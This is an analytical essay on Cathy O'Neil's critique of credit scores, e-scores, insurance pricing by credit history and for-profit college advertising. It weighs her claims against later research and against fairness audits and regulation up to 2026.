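# Cathy O'Neil on credit scoring, e-scores, insurance pricing and targeted advertising to students and voters

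## Credit scores and e-scores

Cathy O'Neil is an American mathematician and the author of *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), a book about the harm that scoring models do to the people they score. She earned a doctorate in algebraic number theory at Harvard and taught at Barnard College, then left in 2007 for the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. Markets collapsed little more than a year later, in the autumn of 2008, and the crash persuaded her that mathematicians had helped to cause it. She later worked as a data scientist at an e-commerce start-up, began a blog called MathBabe, and joined Occupy Wall Street, where she ran weekly meetings on financial reform. A Los Angeles Times (2016) profile reports that she calls herself a data skeptic. In 2016 she founded ORCAA, a firm that audits algorithms.

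O'Neil calls a scoring model a weapon of math destruction, or WMD, if it is opaque, operates at large scale and does damage. A model is opaque if the people it scores cannot see how it reaches its result, or do not know that it exists. Scale matters because a bad score at one bank is a nuisance, while the same score used everywhere can keep a person from getting an apartment or a job. A model that benefits plenty of people still counts as damaging if many others suffer. Most WMDs in the book rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for something the modeler has no data on, as when a lender uses a zip code to guess at willingness to repay. Most are also part of a harmful feedback loop, in which a score worsens a person's position and so appears to confirm itself. O'Neil also uses "feedback loop" for a useful process, in which modelers learn of errors and correct the model. For example,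 if Amazon recommended lawn-care books to teenage girls, clicks would plummet and its engineers would fix the fault.

### A score O'Neil approves of

Chapter 8, on credit, begins with a model O'Neil admires, the FICO credit score, now the US standard. She describes how a small-town banker in the 1950s, deciding on a mortgage, weighed the applicant's race, churchgoing and family troubles as well as the figures. Women and minorities had to assemble an impressive financial record and then find an open-minded lender. The mathematician Earl Isaac and the engineer Bill Fair then devised the FICO formula, which used only the borrower's own finances, mostly debts and the record of paying bills. Banks could predict defaults far more accurately, and by O'Neil's account millions of new customers got credit.

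FICO has a good feedback loop, because the credit agencies can compare scores with actual defaults and adjust the model if people with high scores default more often than it predicts. Borrowers also know roughly how to improve a low score, because FICO tells them to reduce debt, pay on time and stop ordering new cards. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) lets people see the data in their credit files and dispute mistakes, and the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending.

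O'Neil acknowledges that this doesn't always work smoothly. She cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission finding that 5 percent of consumers, an estimated ten million people, had an error on a credit report serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. One woman in Mississippi spent two years trying to get the credit agency Experian to remove a $40,000 debt she no longer owed, and succeeded only after the state's attorney general stepped in. Still, she was able to see her file and complain to the agency.

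### How an e-score works

O'Neil uses "e-score" for an unregulated score of a person's worth as a customer or borrower. Suppose someone in East Oakland, a poor part of the San Francisco Bay Area, opens a credit card company's website. The company can often see her browsing and purchase history, and it can usually locate her computer and look up house prices there. Software then puts her in a statistical "bucket" of people who resemble her on these measures and uses their past behavior to predict hers. Because many people in her neighborhood default, the page shows her a card meant for risky borrowers, with less credit at a higher rate. This takes a moment, and she probably never learns of it. The higher rate then makes it harder for her to keep up with payments, creating a harmful feedback loop.

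E-scores are used for more than loan offers. O'Neil's leading example is Neustar, a Virginia company that sold call-center management services. While the phone rang, its system looked up the caller and estimated how profitable they were likely to be. Promising callers went straight to a person, and the rest waited or were sent to an outsourced overflow center that relied largely on machines.

According to O'Neil, nothing happens when the software puts someone in the wrong bucket. The call center never discovers that it kept a good customer on hold, and the customer has no file to inspect. This is the sharpest contrast she draws with FICO. FICO does have better feedback, but by a smaller margin than chapter 8 suggests. A bank that rejects an applicant over a low FICO score doesn't find out whether that applicant would have repaid, either. But the credit agencies may see how the same person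 handles another lender's loan, and they hold a record that the person can challenge.

Her underlying objection still holds after that correction. FICO's designers built their model to assess how an applicant has behaved in the past, while the designers of e-scores have to rely on how similar people have behaved. When O'Neil teaches ethics to data scientists, she has them design an e-score and asks whether race should be an input. They tell her that this would be unfair and probably illegal. She then asks about zip code, which seems fair to them at first. It takes them a while to see that American neighborhoods reflect a history of segregation, and that using zip codes counts that history against today's applicants. In O'Neil's view, e-scores repeat the 1950s banker's habit of judging applicants by people like them, but at enormous speed.

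O'Neil describes a case at American Express that became public only because the company, as a regulated lender, had to explain its decision to customers in writing. In 2009, early in the recession, it cut some cardholders' spending limits and told them that people who shopped at certain establishments were more likely to fall behind on their payments. Customers could only guess which shop had counted against them. The lower limits could also hurt their credit scores, because the same debt now took up a larger share of their available credit. After press coverage, the company promised not to link stores to risk. It later insisted that it had worded the letters badly and had only ever studied broader patterns.

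ZestFinance is a harder case for O'Neil. Douglas Merrill, a former Google executive, founded the company in 2009 to undercut payday lenders, who make small, very expensive loans to people waiting for a paycheck. Its software processed up to ten thousand data points on each applicant, including whether they capitalized words properly on the form and how long they spent reading it. A typical $500 loan cost $900 after 22 weeks, compared with $1,500 from a payday lender. O'Neil calls this 60 percent lower. That is correct for the charges ($400 compared with $1,000), but the total repaid is 40 percent lower.

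O'Neil accepts that this is an improvement but asks whether it is fair. Poor spelling suggests little schooling, which in the United States correlates with class and race. Immigrants might therefore be charged higher fees, struggle to pay them, and default, which would appear to confirm the model's predictions. This feedback loop is plausible, but O'Neil offers no data showing that it occurs. It would also run faster at the payday lender, whose charges are two and a half times as high. Whether ZestFinance did harm depends on what its customers would have done otherwise, and those who would have gone to the payday lender saved $600.

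### When the credit report becomes the proxy

O'Neil's second complaint concerns regulated credit reports. A credit report is good evidence of whether someone will repay a loan, but employers also use it as evidence of character, and insurers use it to price car insurance. She cites a survey in which nearly half of American employers said they checked the credit reports of potential hires. Employers must ask permission first, but many won't consider applicants who refuse. In a 2012 survey of low- and middle-income families, one in ten participants had heard from an employer that they weren't hired because of a poor credit history.

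Credit checks by employers create a feedback loop in which someone loses a job, misses payments, and then fails to get the next job because of the missed payments. People with savings can keep paying their bills between jobs, so a clean report is partly a sign of wealth. O'Neil notes that white households in 2015 held on average about ten times as much wealth as Black and Hispanic ones. She praises FICO for letting people see and correct their files, but these protections don't help a person whose report is accurate. She proposes that employers not use the data at all. Ten states had banned the practice when she wrote.

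Research on the bans has since complicated O'Neil's argument. In *Deleting a Signal*, Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson found that after states restricted credit checks, Black job-seekers became less likely to find work. They argue that employers without the report rely more on interviews and other impressions, which are less reliable for Black applicants than for white ones. A credit report can be an unfair test of a warehouse worker and still be better than what employers use in its place, a possibility that chapter 8 does not consider.

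### Do the proxies predict default?

O'Neil concedes that proxies "often work" and that this is why investors like them, and she never claims that e-scores are useless as predictions. In *Cathy O'Neil's Weapons of Math Destruction*, a critical review, Collins distinguishes models that fail at their job from models that do it well at some people's expense. The teacher ratings that O'Neil attacks elsewhere in the book belong to the first group, while her concession puts e-scores mostly in the second. Research since 2016 has tended to support that view of e-scores.

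In the best-known test, *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) studied more than 250,000 purchases at a German online furniture shop that let customers pay after delivery. They tried to predict who would fail to pay from ten facts that almost any website can collect, including the type of device, the email provider and the time of day. They used a standard measure of accuracy, which is how often a model ranks a customer who defaulted as riskier than one who paid. Guessing gets 50 percent. The credit bureau's score got 68.3 percent, the ten facts got 69.6, and the two together got 73.6, which shows that the website data held information the bureau did not have.

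Customers who typed their name and address entirely in lower case were more than twice as likely to default, so ZestFinance had reason to look at capital letters. But some of the detail supports O'Neil. One of the stronger signals was whether the customer used an Apple or an Android phone, and having an Apple phone is a good indicator of income. The proxies predict default partly because they reflect who has money.

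Some evidence suggests that using alternative data can widen access to credit. In *The Roles of Alternative Data and Machine Learning in Fintech Lending*, Julapa Jagtiani and Catharine Lemieux (2019) studied Lending Club, the online lender that O'Neil singles out. In 2007 the grades that the company gave its borrowers followed FICO scores closely, with a correlation of about 80 percent. For loans made in 2014 and 2015 the correlation was about 35 percent, yet the grades still predicted repayment well. Some borrowers whom a bank would have classed as subprime got better grades and cheaper loans. Upstart, a lender whose model takes in education and work history, compared its model with a traditional one and reported the results to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, which published them in 2019. By the company's own figures, its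 model approved 27 percent more applicants, at average interest rates 16 percent lower.

Averages like these don't rule out the unfairness O'Neil sees in judging applicants by "people like you," and *Educational Redlining* (Student Borrower Protection Center, 2020) gives a clear example. The center requested quotes from Upstart for hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. On a five-year, $30,000 loan, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid nearly $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University.

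The conventional credit scores that O'Neil contrasts with e-scores have problems too. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that these scores are less accurate for minority and low-income borrowers, largely because those borrowers have thin credit files. Judging people only by their own record works badly when they have hardly any record. O'Neil comes close to this point when she imagines a graduate who returns from five years of aid work in Africa and can't get a loan because he has no credit rating. She uses him to show whom a score based on Facebook friends would favor, then turns to a housecleaner it would hurt. But his case also shows that FICO can't assess someone without a credit history, and the housecleaner may well have a thin file too.

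### What the law covers

The FCRA and ECOA for the most part covered lenders such as Lending Club, though O'Neil implies otherwise. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarizes ECOA as banning discrimination by creditors, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) says the law covers business as well as consumer credit. The ban applies whether the creditor's data came from a credit bureau or a web browser. Lending Club's loans formally came from WebBank, a bank chartered in Utah. ECOA also entitles rejected applicants to the reasons for the decision, although O'Neil says the new platforms could avoid sending embarrassing letters of that kind.

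Her account of the data trade has a similar problem. She illustrates its unregulated side with the story of Helen Stokes, a Philadelphia woman whom a senior living center kept turning away because the screening company RealPage still listed her expunged arrests. But tenant screening falls under the FCRA, and Stokes sued RealPage under that law. She had legal rights but no cheap way to enforce them.

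O'Neil is more accurate about marketing, though she overstates this too. She writes that companies may not use credit scores for marketing and so fall back on e-scores. But the FCRA makes a large exception for lenders, who may buy a list of people who meet their credit criteria if they make each of them a firm offer of credit. This is how "preapproved" card offers come in the mail. Outside that exception she is right, and the law does have a gap there. A woman who sees a worse card on a website, or an ad for a payday loan, hasn't applied for anything, so no lender has rejected her or owes her an explanation.

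In her conclusion, O'Neil argues that people should be alerted whenever someone uses a credit score to vet them, and should have the right to see and correct the data behind it. She wants the FCRA and ECOA to cover e-scores explicitly. She also wants the models open to the public, ideally through a phone app that lets people test how an unpaid bill would change their score. She admires the European rule against reusing personal data for a new purpose because it cuts off the supply of data to data brokers, which compile and sell consumer profiles.

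The CFPB came fairly close to adopting part of this. In December 2024 it proposed a rule that, according to the privacy group EPIC (2025), would have made clear that many data brokers are "consumer reporting agencies" under the FCRA, with the same privacy and accuracy duties as a credit bureau. The rule would also have limited sales of consumer information for purposes such as marketing, according to the law firm Orrick in *CFPB withdraws its proposed rule on data brokers* (2025). This is roughly the gap just described. Brokers objected that the FCRA does not currently cover them, as American Banker reported in *CFPB kills proposal to rein in data brokers*. On May 15, 2025, under new leadership, the agency withdrew the proposal. In its notice, *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), it cited a changed reading of the FCRA, new policy objectives and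 doubts about its legal authority.

ECOA has since become weaker against the kind of zip-code scoring in O'Neil's exercise. Under the old regulation, a lender could be liable for disparate impact, meaning a policy that looks neutral but falls harder on a protected group and has no legitimate business justification. This could cover the use of zip codes in a lending model even if nobody intended harm. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to abandon disparate impact as far as the law allowed, and on April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule eliminating disparate-impact liability from the regulation. The agency had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026).

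The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. National Mortgage News reports in *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* that lenders no longer face federal penalties for unintentional discrimination by algorithms or credit models. A lender that picks zip codes to keep Black applicants out still breaks the law, but someone has to prove the intent. The rule also narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, notes that this ban had stopped lenders from choosing not to market to Black communities. The ban was one of the few parts of lending law that protected people before they applied.

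Courts may still overturn the change. Fair housing organizations sued in Washington on May 27, 2026, as Casey (2026) reported in *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects written arguments to continue into January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on October 29. Mortgage applicants can separately bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court accepted in 2015, but that option is not open to people seeking car loans or credit cards.

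Some states are going the other way. Fourteen attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has had its own disparate-impact rules since late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block them, and its lawyers call them the most aggressive in the country (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

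## Pricing insurance by credit history and other proxies

Car insurers in the United States began using credit reports to help set prices in the mid-1990s. By 2007 every major car insurer did so, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a study that Congress had ordered. An insurer combines items from a customer's credit file, such as late payments, debts close to the credit limit and recent loan applications, into a credit-based insurance score. Insurers use the score to predict the customer's claims, not whether the customer will pay the premium.

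O'Neil attacks these scores in chapter 9, which begins with Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential. In 1896 Hoffman published a 330-page report arguing that Black Americans' lives were so precarious that the whole race was uninsurable. He didn't distinguish a schoolteacher in Boston from a sharecropper in the Mississippi Delta, and apparently never asked whether poverty and poor health care explained the deaths. O'Neil believes today's insurers repeat his error with more data, by placing customers in groups the customers can't see and treating correlation as causation.

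### Bad credit and drunk driving

Her main evidence comes from *The Truth About Car Insurance* (2015), a study by the magazine Consumer Reports of more than two billion price quotes from over 700 companies, covering all 33,419 general zip codes. The researchers invented 20 policyholders with perfect driving records and excellent credit, then changed one trait at a time and recalculated the premium. The quotes reflected real prices because state law requires insurers to follow the pricing formulas they file.

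The most striking result came from Florida, where a single adult with a clean driving record and excellent credit would pay an average of $1,409 a year, according to Money's *Bad Credit Can Be Worse Than a DUI for Raising Auto Insurance*. A drunk-driving conviction raised this to $2,274, while poor credit alone raised it to $3,826. The difference between the last two figures is the $1,552 that O'Neil quotes. She says she cannot imagine more meaningful data for a car insurer than a drunk-driving record, and she objects that insurers give more weight to a proxy when they have direct evidence of how someone drives.

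O'Neil calls these scores e-scores and writes that they include "all sorts of demographic data," but neither description fits well. The inputs the FTC lists all come from the credit file, which customers can inspect and correct under the FCRA. State regulators also supervise how insurers use the scores. By June 2006, 48 states had acted on the practice, and 27 of them had adopted a model law or something close to it. The model law requires insurers to tell applicants that they will use credit data, explain any unfavorable decision based on it, recalculate the price if a credit report was wrong, and file the scoring model with the state. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts keep credit out of car insurance prices altogether. The Consumer Federation of America (2023), an advocacy group, still counted only those three states doing so.

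Her complaint about opacity is sounder. According to Consumer Reports' *The Secret Score Behind Your Rates* (2015), insurers don't have to show customers the score itself, and each insurer's formula differs so much from FICO's that people can't reliably guess their insurance score from their FICO score. Many states let customers ask for an exception after a divorce, serious illness or job loss, but few customers seem to know this. Amica, an insurer with more than 670,000 policies, received about one such request a month.

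### Do the scores predict claims?

The Consumer Reports figures are prices, so they don't show what each kind of driver costs an insurer. O'Neil suggests that a score of this kind "might not correlate with safe driving." The evidence on claims goes against this suggestion, and much of it was available when she wrote.

The FTC used data from five insurers on policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001, and sorted customers into ten equal groups by score. After allowing for age, driving history and other standard factors, it found that insurers paid 1.7 times as much in property damage claims for the lowest-scoring tenth as for the highest. Low scorers filed more claims, but these were about the same size as other customers' claims. This coverage pays for damage to other people's property, so the whole difference can't easily be explained by people short of money claiming for dents that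 richer people might pay for themselves.

The FTC (2007) approved the report by four votes to one. The dissenter, Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour (2007), thought the agency should have demanded the data, and pointed out that it had relied on data that the industry volunteered from a study it had sponsored. That is a fair objection to the exact numbers, but the general pattern is harder to dismiss because the Texas Department of Insurance had also found it in data from six large insurers, after the state legislature ordered a study.

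Carrier Management (2021) reported on a later paper by Robert Hartwig of the University of South Carolina, which an insurers' association released. Hartwig used data from devices in cars to study driving more directly. He found that hard braking and hard acceleration, which are both associated with costlier claims, also correlate with the factors insurers use for pricing, including credit scores.

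Nobody has established why credit predicts claims. Careful people may look after both their bills and their cars, financial stress may distract drivers, or people with low scores may drive more miles. The FTC tested whether people with low scores are riskier because they spend less on maintenance. If so, credit should matter much less for new cars, which haven't had time to wear out. It mattered only slightly less. Among people with the oldest cars, the lowest scorers were 1.81 times as risky as the highest scorers, compared with 1.68 times among people with the newest cars.

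The correlation between credit and risk is real, but it doesn't justify every price. In Florida, poor credit multiplied the premium by 2.7. Nationally, the Consumer Federation of America found that it added 115 percent for drivers with clean records, making the premium 2.15 times as high. Both multiples are larger than the FTC's 1.7. The comparison is rough, because the premiums cover several kinds of claim and "poor credit" is not the same group as the lowest tenth, but some insurers may be charging more than the risk explains.

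The FTC also tested how much the scores act as a proxy for race. Using them raised the predicted risk of Black customers by an average of 10 percent and of Hispanic customers by 4.2 percent. The researchers then added race, ethnicity and neighborhood income to the model to remove any predictive power the scores gained by standing in for them. The increases fell only to 8.9 and 3.5 percent. Within each racial group, low scorers also had more claims than high scorers. Morris and Teitelbaum similarly found, in *Do Credit-Based Insurance Scores Proxy for Income in Predicting Auto Claim Risk?*, that the scores do not act as a proxy for income in a standard model of claims.

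So the scores are not mainly a proxy for race. They still raise what Black drivers pay, because Black customers have lower scores on average, which a history of unequal wealth may partly explain. The FTC tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims equally well with smaller racial differences.

### Tracking devices and shared risk

Consumer Reports campaigned for insurers to price people by how they drive. O'Neil agrees with the aim but distrusts the tracking technology that could achieve it. Progressive, State Farm and Travelers were already offering discounts to customers who let a device record their speed, braking and location. O'Neil imagines a barista who closes a coffee shop in a wealthy New Jersey suburb at 11 p.m., drives home to Newark, and returns before 5 a.m. To save time and a toll, she takes a road lined with bars. Cars on that road at that hour have more accidents,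 so the insurer's software groups her with drunk drivers. O'Neil also expects the discount to become a penalty, with people who refuse tracking paying extra to keep their privacy.

O'Neil admits that the barista runs a higher risk on that road, but she is troubled by the question of who should pay for it. Insurance takes money from the many people who have no accident and gives it to the few who do. If insurers can identify the riskiest customers in advance, they can charge them for their expected losses, and the people who most need cover may be unable to afford it. She has since told Digital Insurance, in the interview *'Cannibalizing their own industry'*, that private insurers will have to agree to pool more risk to survive. Nibbelin (2026), in *Navigating Risk and Fairness in P&C Insurance with Algorithmic Auditing*, reports that O'Neil made a similar case to actuaries at their 2026 spring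 meeting.

Car insurers seem unlikely to predict claims so exactly that no risk is left to insure. Even the lowest-scoring tenth of customers in the FTC's data had only 12 collision claims a year for every hundred cars. Whether a driver has an accident in a given year is still mostly luck, so insurers can still pool the risk. Affordability is a more immediate problem, since nearly every state requires drivers to buy insurance, and a driver may be unable to pay a high premium even if it matches her risk exactly.

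### Risk or profit

O'Neil thinks insurers use credit scores mainly because doing so is profitable. She sees little reason for them to change a system that collects an extra $1,552 a year from a driver with a clean record. The people who pay this extra amount are more likely to be poor. Many need a car for work, and they have few insurance brokers nearby to help them compare prices. Some fall behind on other bills, which lowers their credit scores and raises their next premium.

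However, an insurer that charges low scorers more because they file more claims does not necessarily make extra profit from them. O'Neil's better evidence concerns price optimization, or setting a price by how likely a customer is to shop elsewhere. The Consumer Federation of America told Wisconsin's insurance regulator that Allstate had divided its customers into 100,000 segments in this way, with some getting up to 90 percent off the average rate and others paying 800 percent more. Allstate called the accusations inaccurate, but it also said that using "marketplace considerations" to set prices had been appropriate and consistent with industry practice. O'Neil reads this as an admission and concludes that every other insurer does the same, but she offers no further evidence for that conclusion. She also does not say how many customers were near the extremes.

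If Allstate did what the federation alleged, the FTC's findings don't justify it, because a customer's reluctance to compare prices doesn't cause accidents. One way to look for overcharging of any kind is to compare what insurers collect from a group with what they pay out to it. O'Neil's firm later proposed a test that does this.

### ORCAA's fairness test

ORCAA calls its method "explainable fairness," and O'Neil described it in a law review article with Holli Sargeant and Jacob Appel. *Explainable Fairness* (2022), a set of the firm's slides, lists five steps. The auditor chooses an outcome, such as the price of a policy, and works out which protected group each person belongs to, for example by race or sex. The auditor then measures the average outcome for each group. If the averages differ, the company may propose legitimate reasons for the gap, such as driving records. The auditor measures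 again, accounting for the accepted reasons, and any large gap that remains counts against the company.

O'Neil told Digital Insurance that it is not her job to decide which reasons are legitimate. She calculates how well a factor predicts risk and how closely it tracks race, then shows the results to the insurance commissioner, who decides. In the book, by contrast, she decides such questions herself.

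In the slides' car insurance example, the outcome is the loss ratio, which is losses divided by premium. Suppose a group pays $1,000 in premiums, and the insurer spends $650 on its claims and $250 on expenses and keeps $100 as profit. The loss ratio is 0.65. If another group has the same share of expenses but a loss ratio of 0.55, the insurer is making twice the profit on it. The slides allow that expenses might legitimately differ between races, but say that profit probably can't. The final calculation is a linear regression:

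LR = c + β1·Race + β2·Value + β3·FICO + ε

- LR is the loss ratio on a policy.
- c is a constant, the starting value before the other terms are added.
- Race is 1 if the policyholder is probably white, Asian or Pacific Islander, and 0 otherwise.
- Value is the Bluebook value of the car, a standard estimate of its price.
- FICO is the policyholder's credit score.
- β1, β2 and β3 are the amounts by which the loss ratio changes when Race, Value or FICO goes up by one and the other two stay the same.
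- ε is the error, meaning whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The auditor looks at β1. A value of 0.05 would mean that white and Asian policyholders get back five cents more of each premium dollar than other policyholders with the same credit score and car value. If β1 is very small or statistically insignificant, the insurer passes. A small insurer might therefore pass only because it has too few customers for a gap to be statistically significant.

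The equation includes FICO on the assumption that the regulator has accepted it as legitimate, but O'Neil disputes its legitimacy in her book. If the regulator rejects FICO, it drops out of the equation, and β1 again includes any racial gap that works through credit.

The slides propose a "balancing test" for such decisions, using the credit-based insurance score. The auditor divides the share of variation in the loss ratio that the score explains by the share of variation in the score that race explains. The factor passes if this ratio is high enough and the factor's link to race is weak enough. The regulator sets the cutoffs. But if insurers already charge low scorers just enough to cover their extra claims, the loss ratio will be about the same at every score, and the score will seem to predict nothing and fail the test, however well it predicts claims. Using losses instead of the loss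 ratio would avoid this.

### The Washington, DC, study

ORCAA applied its method in Washington, DC, where the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) hired it to look for unintentional racial bias in car insurance. DISB (2024) collected data from 23 insurers for 2019 to 2021. Insurers don't record race, so ORCAA assigned each person the most likely race based on their first name, surname and address. This mislabels some people, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that inferred race can distort this type of analysis.

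DISB's *Report on Market Conduct Examination* focuses on policies with one car and one driver. White drivers paid $705 a year on average, and Black drivers paid $1,031, $326 more, or 1.46 times as much. Hispanic drivers paid 1.20 times as much as white drivers. After ORCAA adjusted for driving record, the driver's age, the car's age, marital status, the amount of coverage and several other factors, the gap between Black and white drivers was still $271.

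Claims change the picture. Among policies from 2019 and 2020 for which ORCAA could match premiums to losses, it obtained these averages:

| Inferred race | Premium | Losses | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | $710 | $256 | 0.36 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | 0.38 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | 0.43 |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | 0.60 |

Black drivers paid $314 more than white drivers but cost insurers $355 more in claims. The gap reverses on the loss ratio, the measure in ORCAA's 2022 example, because insurers paid out 60 cents of each premium dollar for Black drivers and 36 cents for white drivers. DISB made the premium its main outcome because consumers care about the price they pay, a reasonable choice that largely determined the headline finding. If insurers were overcharging Black drivers as a group to increase profits, as chapter 9 might suggest, the loss ratio for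 Black drivers should be low, but it was the highest of the four groups.

Other results support O'Neil. ORCAA estimated that each claim raised a driver's next premium by only about $30. By contrast, the Consumer Federation of America's *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024) puts the average premium in the District at $557 for drivers with excellent credit and $1,306 for those with poor credit. Quotes from insurance agents were also lower than quotes through other channels, and Black customers were less likely to get quotes from agents, which fits her remark about neighborhoods with few brokers.

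Insurers took the study as vindication. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, in a statement quoted by Carrier Management, said that whenever a group paid more, it also had more accidents and higher losses. NAMIC (2024), which represents mutual insurers, called the method flawed and said the results did not support a finding of unfair discrimination. The Consumer Federation of America emphasized that Black drivers still paid much more after the adjustments, and named credit history as one of the most likely causes. It argued that because the District requires drivers to buy insurance, the District has a special duty to end the gap.

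The insurers are right that the premium gap is no larger than the gap in costs. The federation may be right about credit, but the study can't confirm it because DISB did not collect credit scores, the factor O'Neil criticizes most in her book. DISB suggests that wealth may explain some of the difference in claims, since richer drivers more often have off-street parking, better roads and the money to pay for small repairs. In *DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking Reveals Findings of Study* (2024), DISB proposed to develop its own balancing test for factors such as credit.

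### Colorado's law

Colorado went further in 2021 with SB21-169, a law that bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected traits. ORCAA has helped the state's Division of Insurance put the law into practice since 2022.

The division started with life insurance. In 2023 it drafted a rule for testing whether insurers' data stand in for race. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes how the insurer runs a regression on traditional factors, newer kinds of data and race together. If a newer factor loses much of its effect once race is included, it was partly standing in for race. The FTC had used the same logic on credit scores in 2007.

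A separate rule, Regulation 10-1-1, makes insurers' boards responsible for overseeing their algorithms and requires tests for unfair discrimination. Werner (2024, since updated) reports in *Ensuring Fair Play* that the division proposed extending the rule to private car insurers and health insurers in April 2025, and that the amended regulation took effect on October 15, 2025. Colorado's car insurers now have to show how they oversee and test the data behind their prices, but the regulation does not ban credit scores.

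## Online advertising for for-profit colleges

Chapter 4 of O'Neil's book is about companies that use data to seek out people who look risky to banks and insurers, which mostly use similar data to avoid such customers or charge them more. Her main example is for-profit colleges, which sell degrees and vocational certificates, often online, to students who pay largely with federal loans and grants. She writes that their enrollment tripled between 2004 and 2014, by which time they had 11 percent of American college students.

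At Intent Media, an advertising start-up, O'Neil built models to predict whether visitors to travel websites would buy something or were only browsing. A venture capitalist visiting the office told the staff that people would welcome ads once the ads suited them. In his own case, he joked, that would mean no more ads from the University of Phoenix, a large for-profit college. O'Neil found this strange because he was apparently seeing those ads while she wasn't, or at least hadn't noticed any. She writes that the university aimed its advertising at poor people.

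### How a college finds recruits

O'Neil thinks it is "safe to say" that the objective of an advertising model at a college like Phoenix is to recruit as many students as possible who can get government loans for most of their fees. To find them, the college's analysts can use Google and Facebook, which let advertisers choose an audience by location and online behavior. O'Neil says for-profit colleges favor the poorest zip codes, people who have clicked on ads for payday loans, and people who seem worried about post-traumatic stress. She is describing the industry in general and doesn't cite any college's actual model.

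The college then A/B tests its ads. It shows two versions to similar groups of people, keeps the one that gets more responses, and tests it against a new version. Companies that advertise by mail have done this for decades, but they wait months for results that an online advertiser gets within hours.

For-profit colleges also buy names from lead generators, companies that collect and sell the contact details of likely customers. O'Neil cites a ProPublica report that lead generation accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the colleges' promotional budgets. One ad from 2010 showed the president's photo with the words "Obama Asks Moms to Return to School" and suggested that he had signed a bill to help them, though no such bill existed. People who clicked gave their age and phone number, and a college called them immediately to offer help with borrowing. Another company, Neutron Interactive, posted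 fake job ads to collect phone numbers. Only 5 percent of the people it called were interested in college courses, but colleges paid up to $85 for each of those names.

In her conclusion, O'Neil adds that people who search Google for food stamps see ads for go-between sites that look official. These sites link to the real government forms, but they also pass visitors' names to advertisers, including for-profit colleges. Federal investigators found that calls could start within five minutes of signing up, and one person got more than 180 in a month.

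According to O'Neil, Corinthian, a chain with more than 80,000 students, spent $120 million a year on marketing, which brought in 2.4 million leads, 60,000 new students and $600 million in revenue. By these figures, Corinthian spent about $50 per lead, and 2.5 percent of leads enrolled. Each new student cost $2,000 to recruit and brought in $10,000. This helps explain why colleges would pay as much as $150 for the most promising leads. If 7.5 percent of those leads enroll, a college still spends $2,000 on leads for each new student.

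A for-profit college's advertising model is trained on clicks and enrollments, but its objective doesn't include whether students graduate or find work. O'Neil calls this a feedback loop because poor people borrow to escape poverty and end up deeper in debt. The causal link is weaker than in the loops she describes in lending, where a bad score helps cause the default it predicted.

### The 90-10 rule

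People with little money can be profitable students because the government pays most of the tuition. Under the 90-10 rule, a for-profit college may get at most 90 percent of its revenue from federal student aid. O'Neil explains that the rule was supposed to give students a stake in their own education, but colleges turned it into a business plan. If a student can find $1,000, the college can collect another $9,000 in federal aid without exceeding the limit. Because the limit applies to a college's total revenue, the college can also enroll students who pay nothing themselves, provided that others pay more.

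The government does not check undergraduates' credit before making most of these loans, so students whom a bank would reject can still borrow. The college generally keeps the tuition if a student later defaults. Colleges took full advantage of this arrangement. Darolia, Koedel and colleagues (2014) note in *Do Employers Prefer Workers Who Attend For-Profit Colleges?* that a Senate committee examined 30 for-profit colleges and found that they got over 80 percent of their revenue from federal funds.

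O'Neil says that for-profit colleges recruit combat veterans heavily because financing is easier to get for them. The 90-10 rule gave colleges another reason. Veterans' education benefits come from the federal government, but they used to count toward the 10 percent of revenue that colleges had to get from sources other than federal student aid, so each $1,000 in benefits allowed a college to receive up to $9,000 in student aid. Congress closed this loophole in 2021, and the change took effect in 2023.

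### Are the degrees worth the money?

O'Neil's main evidence that for-profit colleges harm their students is an experiment by Darolia and colleagues, which she attributes to the research center CALDER. The researchers sent 8,914 invented résumés to employers in seven cities. They randomly assigned each résumé a for-profit college, a public community college or no college. Employers responded positively to 11.4 percent of the résumés and requested interviews for 4.9 percent.

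According to O'Neil, the experiment found that employers valued for-profit diplomas less than community college diplomas, and about the same as a high school diploma. Darolia and colleagues found that applicants from community colleges did slightly better than those from for-profit colleges, but the difference was not statistically significant. The community college applicants also did not do significantly better than applicants who hadn't gone to college, a result O'Neil leaves out. In their own summary, *Employers Don’t Prefer For-profit Degrees over Degrees from Community Colleges*, Martorell, Darolia and colleagues conclude that neither kind of college has a large immediate payoff.

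This is still a poor result for the for-profit colleges, because they charged nearly five times as much tuition as community colleges. The experiment was large enough to rule out an advantage for their students of more than about 6 percent of the average response rate.

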